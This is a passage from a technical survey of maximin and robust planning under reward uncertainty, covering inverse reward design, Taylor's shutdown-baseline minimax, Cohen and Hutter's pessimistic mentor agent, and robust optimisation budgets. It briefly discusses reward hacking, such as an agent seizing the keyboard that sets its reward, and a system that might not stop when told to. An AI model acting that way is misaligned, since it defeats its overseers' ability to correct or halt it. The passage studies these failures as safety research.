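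Both methods depend on where the features have their zero. Take two actions and shift the features so that the second action's are all 0. The second action is then worth 0 under every sample, and Rob will choose it unless every sample favours the first. Shifting the features the other way would give the first action the same advantage. The paper concludes that "rewards need a reference point" and tries three:

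- **The initial state.** Rob tends to stay where it is when the samples disagree strongly.
- **The feature totals from training.** Rob falls back on behaviour that resembles what the written reward produced on the training map.
- **All possible trajectories.** Rob subtracts a measure of how much reward each sample makes available on the map as a whole, and so prefers paths that compare well with the alternatives under every sample.

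The training totals worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps were similar to the training maps, so a familiar kind of path was usually still available. They expect the right baseline to depend on the situation.

In the main experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The experiment measured the share of runs in which Rob touched lava. In the easier version, Rob had a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. In the harder version, Rob saw only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and Alice had no feature for lava. A further test modelled reward hacking with two sensors that agreed during training. Afterwards, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target.

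Rob touched lava less often when it planned for the worst sample than when it followed the written reward literally. In the harder version, this advantage held if Alice's reward was a linear function of the raw numbers. All the methods did much worse when Rob first had to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target, because a classifier that has never seen lava may label it as the target. The experiments used small maps and simulated designers. The method also needs a prior that gives some weight to a good approximation of the true reward.

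Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that Rob's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava. They expected that asking the designer further questions would solve this problem. Liampas (2023) builds such a system in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. It collects batches of new environments and asks a person which of several reward functions produces the best behaviour in each. It then updates the posterior, while a worst-case planner keeps the robot cautious. As the answers narrow the posterior, the worst case for a harmless new feature rises, and the robot can stop avoiding it.

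### Shutting down as the baseline

Rob's best baseline was familiar behaviour, but Jessica Taylor proposed that an AI system should measure every candidate against what would happen if the system shut down. The aim was to limit its impact on the world. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, dates Taylor's post, *Minimax as an approach to reduced-impact AI*, to 2 April 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (November 2015) describes Taylor as a research fellow at the institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI.

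Taylor works with utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. She shifts each candidate function so that its expected value is 0 if the system shuts down, and then applies maximin. Shutting down has a worst case of 0, so the policy the system chooses must have a worst case of at least 0. Under every candidate, the expected value of that policy is therefore at least as high as that of shutting down.

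This guarantee may prevent the system from acting at all. If the set contains both v and −v, a policy that raises v by 10 lowers −v by 10, so its worst case is −10 or lower. Any policy that changes the expected value of v in either direction is therefore worse than shutting down. The system can act only in ways that leave that value unchanged, and there may be none. The same problem arises without an exact opposite if every available action makes things worse under some candidate, which becomes more likely as the candidates cover more aspects of the world.

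Even when useful action is possible, giving the candidate reward functions a common zero doesn't fix their relative scales. Suppose a system has ten hours to divide between two candidates that both start at 0. Each hour raises the first by 1 or the second by 0.1. Maximin spends about nine hours on the second, so that both end at about 0.91. If the second candidate were simply expressed in units a tenth of the size, maximin would split the time equally.

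Taylor considers adding a small term for a main goal u, so that the system maximises

ε × E[u] + min { E[v] : v in the set }

Since shutting down is still an option, the loss to any candidate can be at most ε times the gain in u. Allowing this small loss lets the system act. However, Taylor warns that it might not stop when told to. If it had lowered its score under some candidates while pursuing u and then learnt that u was wrong, it might try to raise the lowest scores instead of shutting down.

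The guarantee also applies only to expected values calculated from the system's observations, so people with more information may expect a loss where the system's calculation shows none. The baseline is hard to calculate because it requires predicting what people would do without the system, including what other AI systems they would build.

Maximin can still learn from evidence. In Taylor's example there are two utility functions and three outcomes:

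| Outcome | Value under v1 | Value under v2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 5 |
| x3 | 3 | 3 |

With no evidence, maximin chooses the compromise x3, worth 3. Suppose instead that the system will first see a signal that points to the correct utility function 75% of the time. It can plan to choose x1 if the signal points to v1 and x2 if it points to v2. If v1 is correct, the plan is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75, and by symmetry it is worth the same if v2 is correct. The plan's worst case is therefore 3.75, which is better than the compromise's 3, and the system needs no prior probabilities for the two utility functions.

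The gain depends on choosing the plan before the signal arrives. Suppose the system waits, sees the signal for v1 and then applies maximin with both utility functions still in the set. The outcome x1 has a worst case of 0, so the system goes back to choosing x3. This creates a conflict that Taylor could not resolve. Designers want the system to take into account everything they already know, so that the guarantee is trustworthy. But evidence that the system takes as given before choosing a policy can no longer help it tell the candidates apart in this way.

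### Pessimism with a mentor

The agent in Taylor's example gets its signal without giving anything up, but an agent often has to try a new action to find out whether that action is safe. Suppose a delivery robot comes to a bridge that would save time under every candidate except one, in which the bridge collapses. The worst case of crossing is the collapse, so the robot never crosses. Its other journeys provide no evidence about the bridge, so without outside information it may never rule out the candidate in which the bridge collapses.

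*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this by giving the agent a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent is uncertain which world-model is correct. A world-model predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after any history of actions, so this uncertainty covers both the reward and the consequences of actions.

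A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent keeps a posterior over world-models and adds them to its candidate set, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set, without weighting the models by probability. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, an agent with β = 0.8 considers the first two, and one with β = 0.95 considers the first three.

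At each step the agent decides whether to act or to defer:

1. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates the mentor's value in that world.
2. It compares this with its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount.
3. If the mentor's value is higher, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

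Values run from 0 to 1. If the mentor's sampled value is 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.3, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.2. It defers more often when the mentor's apparent advantage is bigger. The mentor may then cross the bridge, and the agent sees the result without having chosen to take the risk itself.

The first main result is that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment is in a countable list of world-models, that the mentor's policy is in a countable list of policies, and that actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. Roughly, whenever the mentor seems able to do much better than the agent, the agent keeps deferring often enough to learn what the mentor's behaviour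 leads to. Its leading world-models eventually predict those consequences correctly, so it can do at least as well acting on its own.

The agent can match the mentor's value without copying the mentor. In one example, choosing heads earns a reward of 1 and choosing tails earns 0.5, and the mentor decides by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

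The second result concerns safety. For any event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe, with high probability either E never happens or the mentor, not the agent, takes the action that first causes it. The designers don't have to know how to define E.

The proof compares the true world-model with an alternative that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no observation can favour the true model over the alternative. If β is high enough, the alternative therefore stays in the candidate set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses an action with a positive worst-case value, or defers if there is none. The safety result does not require actual rewards to stay above 0. The performance result uses that assumption to ensure that the agent's worst-case value is 0 only finitely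 often.

The safety result does need an assumption of its own. The list of world-models must include everything computable within certain limits on time and memory, and a program must be able to recognise E within related limits. Under these conditions, the probability that the agent ever causes E first is at most

(1 − β) / (prior probability of the rival model)

If the rival's prior probability is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999. More complicated events generally have less probable rivals and require more pessimism. The theorem can also cover the event of taking an action that leads to catastrophe only much later, but recognising such an action may take more computation than the limits allow. The theorem doesn't distinguish bad events from good ones, so here too the agent wouldn't get Rob's pot of gold unless the mentor went first.

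Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about reward hacking. An agent might consider two explanations of its reward. The reward could reflect how satisfied its operators are, or it could be whatever number someone types on a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard would yield high reward under the second explanation and low reward under the first. An agent that maximised its average reward across the explanations might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with both explanations in its set would have a reason to leave the keyboard alone.

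Deferral uses up the mentor's time, and neither result limits how much. The performance guarantee holds only in the limit, so the agent could take arbitrarily long to match the mentor. In a forum post of the same title (2020), Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and would be less likely to surpass a human mentor. At a level of β that people could trust, it might never become much better than human. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, worries that such an agent might always defer and so be useless. For any fixed β, the theorem rules out permanent deferral, but deferral could still last longer than anyone would be willing to wait. The ideal agent also can't be computed in practice, and Cohen was unsure whether any workable approximation would keep the safety result.

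## Computing the policy with the best worst case

No computer could run Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent, which is uncertain about the whole world. The problem is much easier when the agent knows how its environment works and is uncertain only about the reward. Even then, there are too many policies and rewards to check one by one. A grid of 100 cells with four moves in each has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies alone, and the candidate set usually contains infinitely many rewards.

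### A game over feature totals

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the agent in Wald's game picks a vector of feature totals μ from F, the set of all totals that some policy can produce. The opponent picks a weight vector w from the candidate set R. The agent receives w·μ and the opponent loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum.

Whoever moves second in such a game can respond to the other's choice. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928, gives conditions under which this is no advantage:

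max over μ of min over w of w·μ = min over w of max over μ of w·μ

Both sets must be closed, bounded and convex. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. F is convex because an agent that tosses a coin between two policies gets the average of their totals. R is convex if linear inequalities define it, as they do for a near-optimal expert. A designer with a short list of candidates can add all their weighted averages without changing any policy's worst case, because a policy's value under a weighted average of two rewards lies between its values under each. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves the equality for convex sets of rewards. It also shows that the agent can base each action on its current state alone.

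The robot in the original delivery example gained nothing from randomising. Suppose it now has two other routes, one across the lawn and one past the bedroom windows, where it makes noise. Both candidate reward functions give prompt delivery a weight of 1. One also gives noise a weight of −1, and the other gives trampled lawn a weight of −1.

| Route | Prompt delivery | Trampled lawn | Noise | Value if noise is bad | Value if trampling is bad |
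|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 90 | 60 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Windows | 80 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The lawn route has a worst case of 30 and the window route has a worst case of 40. If the robot crosses the lawn with probability p, its expected value is 40 + 50p if noise is bad and 80 − 50p if trampling is bad. Both values are 60 at p = 0.4. Any other p lowers one of them, so 60 is the best worst case.

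If the opponent moves first and puts a share q of its weight on the noise candidate, the lawn route is worth 30 + 60q and the window route 80 − 40q. The opponent minimises the higher of these values by choosing q = 0.5, which makes both routes worth 60. The least favourable reward at equilibrium is therefore a blend that puts −0.5 on each nuisance. Of all the possible blends, this one leaves the agent with the least value, even if the agent knows the reward in advance.

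Finding this reward and then planning for it in the ordinary way is not enough, because the agent also needs the mixing probabilities. The robot is indifferent between the routes under the blend, so an ordinary planner might always cross the lawn, with a worst case of 30. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), McMahan, Gordon and Blum pointed out that the best response to the opponent's equilibrium choice is in general not the agent's equilibrium policy.

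The guarantee of 60 is an average over the coin toss. If trampling is bad, the robot still tramples the lawn on 40% of its trips, and each of those trips is worth only 30. The guarantee is of little use to an owner who would object to a single bad trip.

McMahan and colleagues studied a robot that must reach a goal while hidden sensors watch parts of the building. The robot can't tell when a sensor sees it, so it learns nothing about the costs as it moves. Without that assumption, planning would have to include the value of gathering information, which makes the problem much harder. For a finite list of cost functions, their double oracle algorithm builds up a shortlist for each player:

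1. Solve the game using only the policies and cost functions on the shortlists.
2. Add the best policy against the opponent's current mixture, and the worst cost function for the agent's current mixture.
3. Repeat until neither step adds anything new.

Each round also gives an upper and a lower bound on the value of the full game, so the designer can stop early with a known limit on the error. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, the algorithm took 18.3 seconds, while a general solver given the whole problem took 8,713 seconds. The general solver was running short of memory, which exaggerates the gap, but the double oracle was also much faster on smaller grids.

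### An exact method

The rewards consistent with an expert don't come as a list. Huang and colleagues write the problem as a linear program, in which both the goal and the constraints are linear:

maximise z, subject to z ≤ w·μ for every w in R, and μ in F

Here z is the value that the agent can guarantee. Each candidate reward adds one constraint, so there are usually infinitely many. A solver can work without the full list if it has a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a proposed answer and either accepts it or returns a constraint that the answer violates.

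Huang and colleagues first build such a test for reward weights. To check whether w′ is consistent with an expert whose feature totals are μ_E and whose tolerance is ε:

1. Use an ordinary planner to find the best policy under w′. Call its feature totals μ′.
2. If w′·μ′ is at most w′·μ_E + ε, accept w′.
3. Otherwise reject w′ and return the constraint w·μ_E ≥ w·μ′ − ε, which every consistent w satisfies and w′ does not.

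In the earlier example of the owner who took the shortcut, suppose ε is 0 and we test a lawn weight of −1. The planner finds the familiar route, which scores 50, while the owner's shortcut scores 40, so the test rejects −1. It returns the constraint 100 + 60w ≥ 50, which rules out every weight below −0.83.

The solver must also check whether some policy can produce a proposed list of feature totals. A classic result in combinatorial optimisation shows that anyone who can efficiently maximise every linear function over a convex set can also efficiently test whether a point belongs to it. Maximising w·μ over F is planning for a known reward w, so the same planner can be used for the second test.

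The two tests can be combined into one for a proposed pair (μ, z). The combined test first checks that μ belongs to F, then finds the consistent weights w* that minimise w·μ. If z ≤ w*·μ, the pair is feasible. If z is greater, the test returns the constraint z ≤ w*·μ.

The ellipsoid method uses these answers to narrow the search for a solution. It starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain every possible solution and tests the centre. If the centre fails, the violated constraint shows which side to discard, and the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. Each step shrinks the volume enough that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

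This yields the best feature totals, but the agent needs a policy that achieves them. To confirm that the totals are achievable, the second test calls the planner on many weight vectors. The best totals are a weighted average of the totals of the policies the planner returns. Another linear program finds the weights in that average, and the agent uses them as the probabilities in its random mixture of those policies. If the planner is exact and runs in polynomial time, the whole method also runs in polynomial time.

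The method depends on the value being linear in w once the policy is fixed. Subtracting the value of a fixed baseline policy preserves this linearity. Minimax regret instead uses the value of the best policy for each reward, so the result is no longer linear in w. Lazzati and Metelli observe that finding the largest regret means maximising a convex function, which is computationally hard in general because a search can stop at one corner of the set when another corner has larger regret.

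### Follow the perturbed leader

The exact method runs one ellipsoid search inside another, which is slow in practice. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a simpler loop based on follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm for making repeated decisions. The agent and the opponent play T rounds. In each round:

1. The agent adds up the opponent's past weights, adds a random number to the total for each feature, and plans for the result as if it were the reward.
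2. The opponent adds up the agent's past feature totals, adds random numbers in the same way, and picks the consistent weights that give the result the lowest value.

At the end, the agent picks one of its T policies at random and follows it. In the lawn-and-windows game, too many trips past the windows would lead the opponent to choose the noise candidate, which would make the lawn route look better in later rounds. The random numbers stop either player from reacting too predictably to small changes in the totals. They range up to k√T for k features, so they matter less as the totals grow.

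The proof compares each player's results with the best single choice in hindsight. Over T rounds, neither player falls behind that choice by more than some amount B, which grows like √T. It follows that

- the final mixture's worst case is at most B/T below the average payoff in the game;
- the average payoff is at most B/T below what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same rewards;
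- that policy would have earned at least the maximin value, because the opponent's average reward is itself a candidate.

The mixture is therefore within 2B/T of the best possible worst case. With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the error is at most

k² (6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and the constant is large. With five features and 5,000 rounds, the bound on the error at 90% confidence is about 4.6, on a scale where no policy can be worth more than 5. In practice the loop seems to converge much sooner. On a 50-by-50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

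Planners for large problems are rarely exact. If the planner misses a policy better than the expert's, the consistency test may accept weights it should reject. It might even accept two weight vectors and reject their midpoint. Huang and colleagues show that any wrongly accepted weights are only slightly inconsistent, and that shrinking them a little makes them consistent, because the expert's shortfall shrinks in proportion. The loop therefore keeps its guarantee with a small extra error.

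### Maximin and apprenticeship learning

Apprenticeship learning also uses an expert's demonstrations, and it too can take the form of a game. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, have the agent

choose the π that maximises min { w·μ(π) − w·μ_E : w in R }

This is the baseline rule from the previous section, with the expert as the baseline. Huang and colleagues use a small example to show how it differs from plain maximin. The example has two routes and two basic reward functions, w₁ and w₂. The expert takes the top route, and the tolerance ε is 25.

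| Route | Value under w₁ | Value under w₂ | Worst-case value | Worst-case gain over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 |

Under w₂ the expert scores 20 less than the best route, which is within the tolerance, so both rewards are consistent with the demonstration. Apprenticeship learning chooses the top route because the bottom one would do worse than the expert under w₁. Maximin chooses the bottom route, which guarantees 90.

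Maximin uses the expert only to decide which rewards are possible, so it may choose a policy that is worse than the expert's under the true reward. A very small tolerance can also change the choice. If the candidates include all blends of w₁ and w₂, a tolerance of 1 allows a blend under which the top route is worth 89 and the bottom 90, so maximin no longer chooses the expert's route. The agent would give up as much as 10 under w₁ to gain 1 in the worst case.

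Syed and Schapire wanted to improve on an earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which matches the expert's feature totals and so produces a policy that scores about the same as the expert's. Their game can produce a better policy if the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. The opponent may then use only non-negative weights that add up to 1. A policy that collects more of every good feature and less of every bad one than the expert beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

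This restriction also allows a faster loop. In each round, the agent plans for the current weights, and the algorithm then lowers the weight on the features where the agent did well compared with the expert. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Huang and colleagues can't use this method because it keeps a separate weight for every corner of the opponent's set, and a set of consistent rewards may have exponentially many corners. Syed and Schapire's set has only one corner per feature.

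When there is no expert, Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, which gives plain maximin. The opponent then puts all its weight on the feature the agent has collected least of, so the agent tries to raise its lowest total.

### Tests on a grid and a balancing task

Huang and colleagues tested their loop with expert demonstrations on a 10×10 grid, which had four terrains with rewards between −0.5 and 0 and a target worth 10. The agent then had to reach the target on a 50×50 grid where a fifth terrain covered about a fifth of the cells. The expert's choices provide no evidence about that terrain, so its weight can be as low as the designer's limits allow.

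Over 100 runs, the maximin agent avoided the fifth terrain completely and divided its time among the other four much as the expert did. The comparison agent knew the true rewards of the four familiar terrains but had a random negative reward for the fifth, and it often crossed that terrain. This is a weak baseline because it treats a guess as certain. The experiment also used only maps on which the agent could reach the target under every consistent reward, so the agent never had to choose between crossing unknown ground and giving up.

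When each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the maximin agent kept further from the unknown terrain. It still strayed onto that terrain occasionally, but much less often than the comparison agent.

The second task was cartpole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Huang and colleagues added a blue zone to the left of the centre and a yellow zone to the right. Expert A had practised with only the blue zone, which subtracted 2 points per step, and expert B with only the yellow zone, which added 2 points per step. Both experts tended to move right. The agent faced both zones and saw the experts' behaviour but not the rewards.

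With expert A alone, the agent stayed in a narrow strip slightly to the right of the centre and avoided both zones. Adding expert B extended its range to the right, into the yellow zone, because B's behaviour ruled out candidate rewards that made that zone very harmful. The agent learned to balance the pole by trial and error, so its plans were not necessarily optimal and the exact guarantee did not apply. The result still shows that the loop can work on a task with continuous movement.

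### One worst reward or a new one at every step

In all these games the opponent picks one reward function for the whole task. Many methods in robust planning instead let the opponent pick the worst reward separately in each state. The planner can then work backwards one step at a time, as in ordinary dynamic programming, using the worst reward at each state in place of a known reward.

Gadot and colleagues show that if a designer applies this step-by-step method to a candidate set that links the rewards in different states, the method solves the problem for a larger set instead. As with the ice-and-mud path, the larger set includes every combination of the rewards that are possible in each state separately.

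Suppose the designer believes that the squared errors in the nominal reward sum to at most α² over all states. The step-by-step method allows an error of size α in every state at once. On a grid of 2,500 cells, this raises the maximum combined error (the square root of that sum) from α to √2500 α, or 50α.

Choosing the worst case separately for each state is popular because robust planning is NP-hard in general when the environment's dynamics are uncertain. Uncertainty about the reward alone is easier to handle, because it doesn't change which states a policy visits. Gadot and colleagues give a method that improves the policy in small steps and converges to the one with the best worst case when the set of candidate rewards links the states. For some of these sets, a formula gives the worst-case reward directly.

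They compared the two kinds of set on a small problem in which the designer knew the nominal reward but the true rewards had correlated random errors. They trained policies with a range of α values and tested them on 1,000 random rewards. Averaged over the worst 5% of results, the policies trained against a single linked reward did better, and their performance depended less on α. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step version more reliable when they had only a few samples of the reward, so its extra caution can still help when the candidate set is too small.

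### Confidence sets of value functions

Some methods use a set of candidate value functions instead of a set of rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, methods often estimate the optimal value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts optimally afterwards. The set of value functions that fit the data also reflects uncertainty about how the environment works.

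*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) distinguishes two ways of being pessimistic about such candidates. Policy-centred pessimism, which is maximin, finds each policy's lowest value across the candidates and chooses the policy for which that value is highest. Value-centred pessimism instead finds the candidate under which the best policy earns least, then follows the policy that is best under that candidate.

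Existing methods often use the second version because a candidate optimal value function contains the value of the best policy but not of every other policy. They therefore can't calculate the worst case of an arbitrary policy directly. Liu and colleagues show with a choice between two actions how badly this can turn out:

| Action | Value under candidate 1 | Value under candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
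| x | 1 | 0.49 |
| y | 0 | 0.51 |

The best action is x under candidate 1, where it is worth 1, and y under candidate 2, where it is worth 0.51. Value-centred pessimism selects candidate 2, because its best action is worth less, and chooses y, which is worth nothing if candidate 1 is true. Policy-centred pessimism compares the worst case for each action, 0.49 for x and 0 for y, and chooses x, which loses at most 0.02 compared with the best action.

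The minimax theorem doesn't justify reversing the order here, because the two candidates don't form a convex set. Even if we added all their blends, both actions would be worth 0.5 under the least favourable blend, so planning for that blend could still produce y. The example also assumes the agent must pick one action. If it can randomise, the strict maximin policy is to toss a fair coin between x and y, which is worth 0.5 under both candidates. This raises the worst case by 0.01 but halves the value under candidate 1.

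Liu and colleagues propose a rule that recovers the models of the environment behind the candidate value functions. It then chooses a policy, possibly random, to minimise the largest shortfall from the best policy across those models, giving less weight to models that fit those functions poorly. This is closer to Savage's regret than to Wald's maximin, but it also keeps the agent from relying entirely on one candidate. If a third action were worth 0.99 under two candidates that disagreed completely about x and y, the rule would choose the third action, while value-centred pessimism would gamble on x or y.

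A better decision rule can't always make up for gaps in the data. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with only four candidate value functions, where the first action leads to one of two branches. An agent that knew the environment could earn 1 at the end of either branch. A familiar action earns it in one branch, but in the other the agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which earns −2. Both branches have the same value under the candidates, so narrowing them down doesn't show the agent which branch is safe. The number of records the agent needs to learn this can grow without limit as the problem gets larger and the reward difference between the first actions gets smaller.

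## The price of robustness

Even a perfectly computed maximin policy gives up value when the reward it guards against turns out to be false. In the original delivery example, a robot that takes the familiar route instead of the shortcut loses 50 if r1 is true and gains 10 if r2 is true. If r1 has probability q, caution changes the robot's average result by

10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

As before, caution gives the robot a higher expected reward only if q, the probability of r1, is below one sixth. Caution lowers the expected reward by 20 if q is 50%, and by 44 if q is 90%.

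Suppose r1 is the nominal reward, the designer's single best estimate. The price of robustness is the value under r1 that the robot gives up for protection, which here is 50. A small change in r2 can raise this price from 0 to 50. If the lawn's weight under r2 is −0.83, the shortcut's worst case is 50.2, so the robot takes the shortcut and gives up nothing. At −0.84, the shortcut's worst case is 49.6, so the robot switches to the familiar route and gives up 50 under r1 to raise its worst case by 0.4.

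Choosing between the routes at random gives partial protection. As the robot shifts probability from the shortcut to the familiar route, each unit gained in the worst case lowers the value under the nominal reward by five units. A designer who accepts a worst case of 45 can have the robot toss a fair coin and still expect 75 if r1 is true. *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2006) shows how to compute the whole trade-off when only the rewards are uncertain. The method finds every policy whose nominal value cannot rise without lowering its worst case.

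All of these drawbacks depend on the candidate set. Most work on reducing them has focused on choosing a smaller set without losing much safety.

### Complete protection

This work began in operations research, with linear programs. A linear program is a problem of choosing quantities to maximise a linear objective within linear constraints. For example, a factory might choose how much of each product to make, limited by the steel it has in stock. The coefficients, such as the steel each product uses, are often estimates. The same methods apply to rewards, because a guarantee on a policy's value is also a linear constraint that must hold for every candidate reward function.

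Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, required a plan to satisfy its constraints for every value the coefficients could take. When each coefficient has its own range, this means setting all of them to their worst values at once. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1999), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this extremely conservative, but they also give reasons for wanting some protection. A bridge, for example, must withstand forces that differ slightly from those in the designer's calculation.

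Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust optimization* (2002) gives the example of an antenna with 40 rings. The designer sets the strength of each ring so that the antenna's response is close to 1 in the wanted directions and as small as possible elsewhere. The design that was best without errors had an unwanted response of only 0.018, but random errors of at most 0.1% in the ring strengths raised it to between 97 and 536. A design fully protected against such errors had an unwanted response of 0.110, which barely changed when the errors occurred. That is six times the first design's error-free figure, but nobody could build the first design accurately enough to achieve that figure.

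Protection often sacrifices less performance than this. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski examined 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs. With random errors of 0.01% in the uncertain coefficients, the ordinary solutions to 13 of the problems broke some constraint by more than 50%. Replacing the fragile solutions with ones that could withstand errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

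Complete protection guards against all the errors taking their worst values together, which rarely happens if the errors are random and independent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore proposed a smaller set, an ellipsoid around the nominal values. Suppose an investor puts a share x_i of a dollar into stock i, whose return averages p_i and may differ from that by up to σ_i. The worst-case return over the ellipsoid is

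Σ p_i x_i − θ √(Σ σ_i² x_i²)

where θ sets the size of the ellipsoid. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of earning less than this is below exp(−θ²/2). At θ = 6, that is less than one in ten million. In the antenna problem, the ellipsoid reduced the unwanted response from 0.110 to 0.065 and still gave ample protection against random errors.

The ellipsoid can protect the investor without containing the true returns. Suppose every stock's return is always at one end of its range. With more than 36 stocks, an ellipsoid with θ = 6 contains none of the combinations of returns that could occur, but the investor is still safe because gains on some stocks offset losses on others. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that the method is suitable only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that large ones are rare.

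### The uncertainty budget

The square root in the ellipsoid's formula turns a linear program into a harder kind of problem. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) obtains similar savings while keeping the problem linear. Its uncertainty budget, Γ, limits how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values at once.

For reward learning, suppose there are n weights, and weight j lies within d_j of its nominal value ŵ_j. A policy that collects a total μ_j of feature j can lose at most d_j|μ_j| through an error in that weight. The policy's worst-case value is

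ŵ·μ − (the sum of the Γ largest possible losses d_j|μ_j|)

The subtracted sum is the protection term. A budget of 0 gives the nominal value, and a budget of n gives Soyster's complete protection. The budget Γ need not be a whole number. For example, a budget of 2.5 counts the two largest losses in full and half of the third.

The designer doesn't need to know in advance which losses will be largest. For a given policy, the opponent solves a small linear program that divides the budget among the weights, giving each at most 1. By duality, the most the opponent can take equals the minimum of

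Γq + Σ p_j, subject to q + p_j ≥ d_j|μ_j| and q, p_j ≥ 0

Here q is a threshold, and p_j is the amount by which loss j exceeds it. The planner's objective already favours a small protection term, so the planner can choose q and the p_j along with the policy. The result is one linear program only slightly larger than the original.

How safe is a budget below n? Let η_j be the error in weight j as a fraction of the largest possible error, counted as positive when it hurts the policy. Bertsimas and Sim assume that the η_j are independent and symmetric around zero. The policy falls short of its worst-case value only if

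Σ γ_j η_j > Γ

where γ_j is 1 for each loss that the budget covers. For any other loss, it is the ratio of that loss to the smallest covered one, so it is never more than 1. For any positive number t, the chance of this is at most e^(−tΓ) times the average of exp(t Σ γ_j η_j). Independence splits that average into n factors, and symmetry keeps each factor below exp(t²/2). The chance is therefore at most exp(nt²/2 − tΓ). Setting t = Γ/n makes this as small as possible:

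chance of falling short ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n)

The budget therefore has to grow only in proportion to √n, while complete protection grows with n. Bertsimas and Sim also prove a sharper bound by counting coin tosses. This table gives the budget that each bound requires for a failure chance of 1%:

| Uncertain terms, n | Γ from exp(−Γ²/2n) | Γ from the sharper bound | Sharper Γ as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
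| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

With 200 terms, the designer can ignore most of the combinations that Soyster's method guards against, but with five terms the designer can't ignore any. Five fair coins all land tails about 3% of the time, which is more than 1%.

### Prices in three problems

Bertsimas and Sim first tested the budget on a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The problem had 200 items, and each item's weight could be up to 10% above or below its nominal value.

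| Γ | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit | Value given up |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 45% | 0.13% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| 82 | about 5 in a billion | 3.29% |
| 200 | 0 | 5.5% |

Accepting a 0.57% chance of failure, instead of requiring near certainty of success, reduces the loss in objective value by more than two thirds.

For the second test, they took a portfolio of 150 stocks from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. Average returns rise evenly from about 1.15 per dollar for stock 1 to 1.20 for stock 150, but the stocks with higher average returns are also riskier. Stock 1's return can differ from its average by up to 0.024, and stock 150's by up to 0.29.

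| Γ | Bound on the chance of earning less than the worst-case value | Average return | Lowest simulated return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 1.200 | 0.911 | 0.289 |
| 5 | 37% | 1.184 | 1.093 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 23% | 1.178 | 1.108 | 0.019 |
| 15 | 13% | 1.172 | 1.121 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 6% | 1.168 | 1.125 | 0.013 |
| 40 | 0.07% | 1.168 | 1.125 | 0.013 |
| 45 | 0.02% | 1.150 | 1.127 | 0.024 |

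A budget of 5 lowers the average return by less than two cents and removes more than nine tenths of the variation. Between 20 and 40 the portfolio stays the same, so the extra safety in the second column comes only from promising the investor less. Above about 40 the portfolio changes completely, the average return falls and the standard deviation rises.

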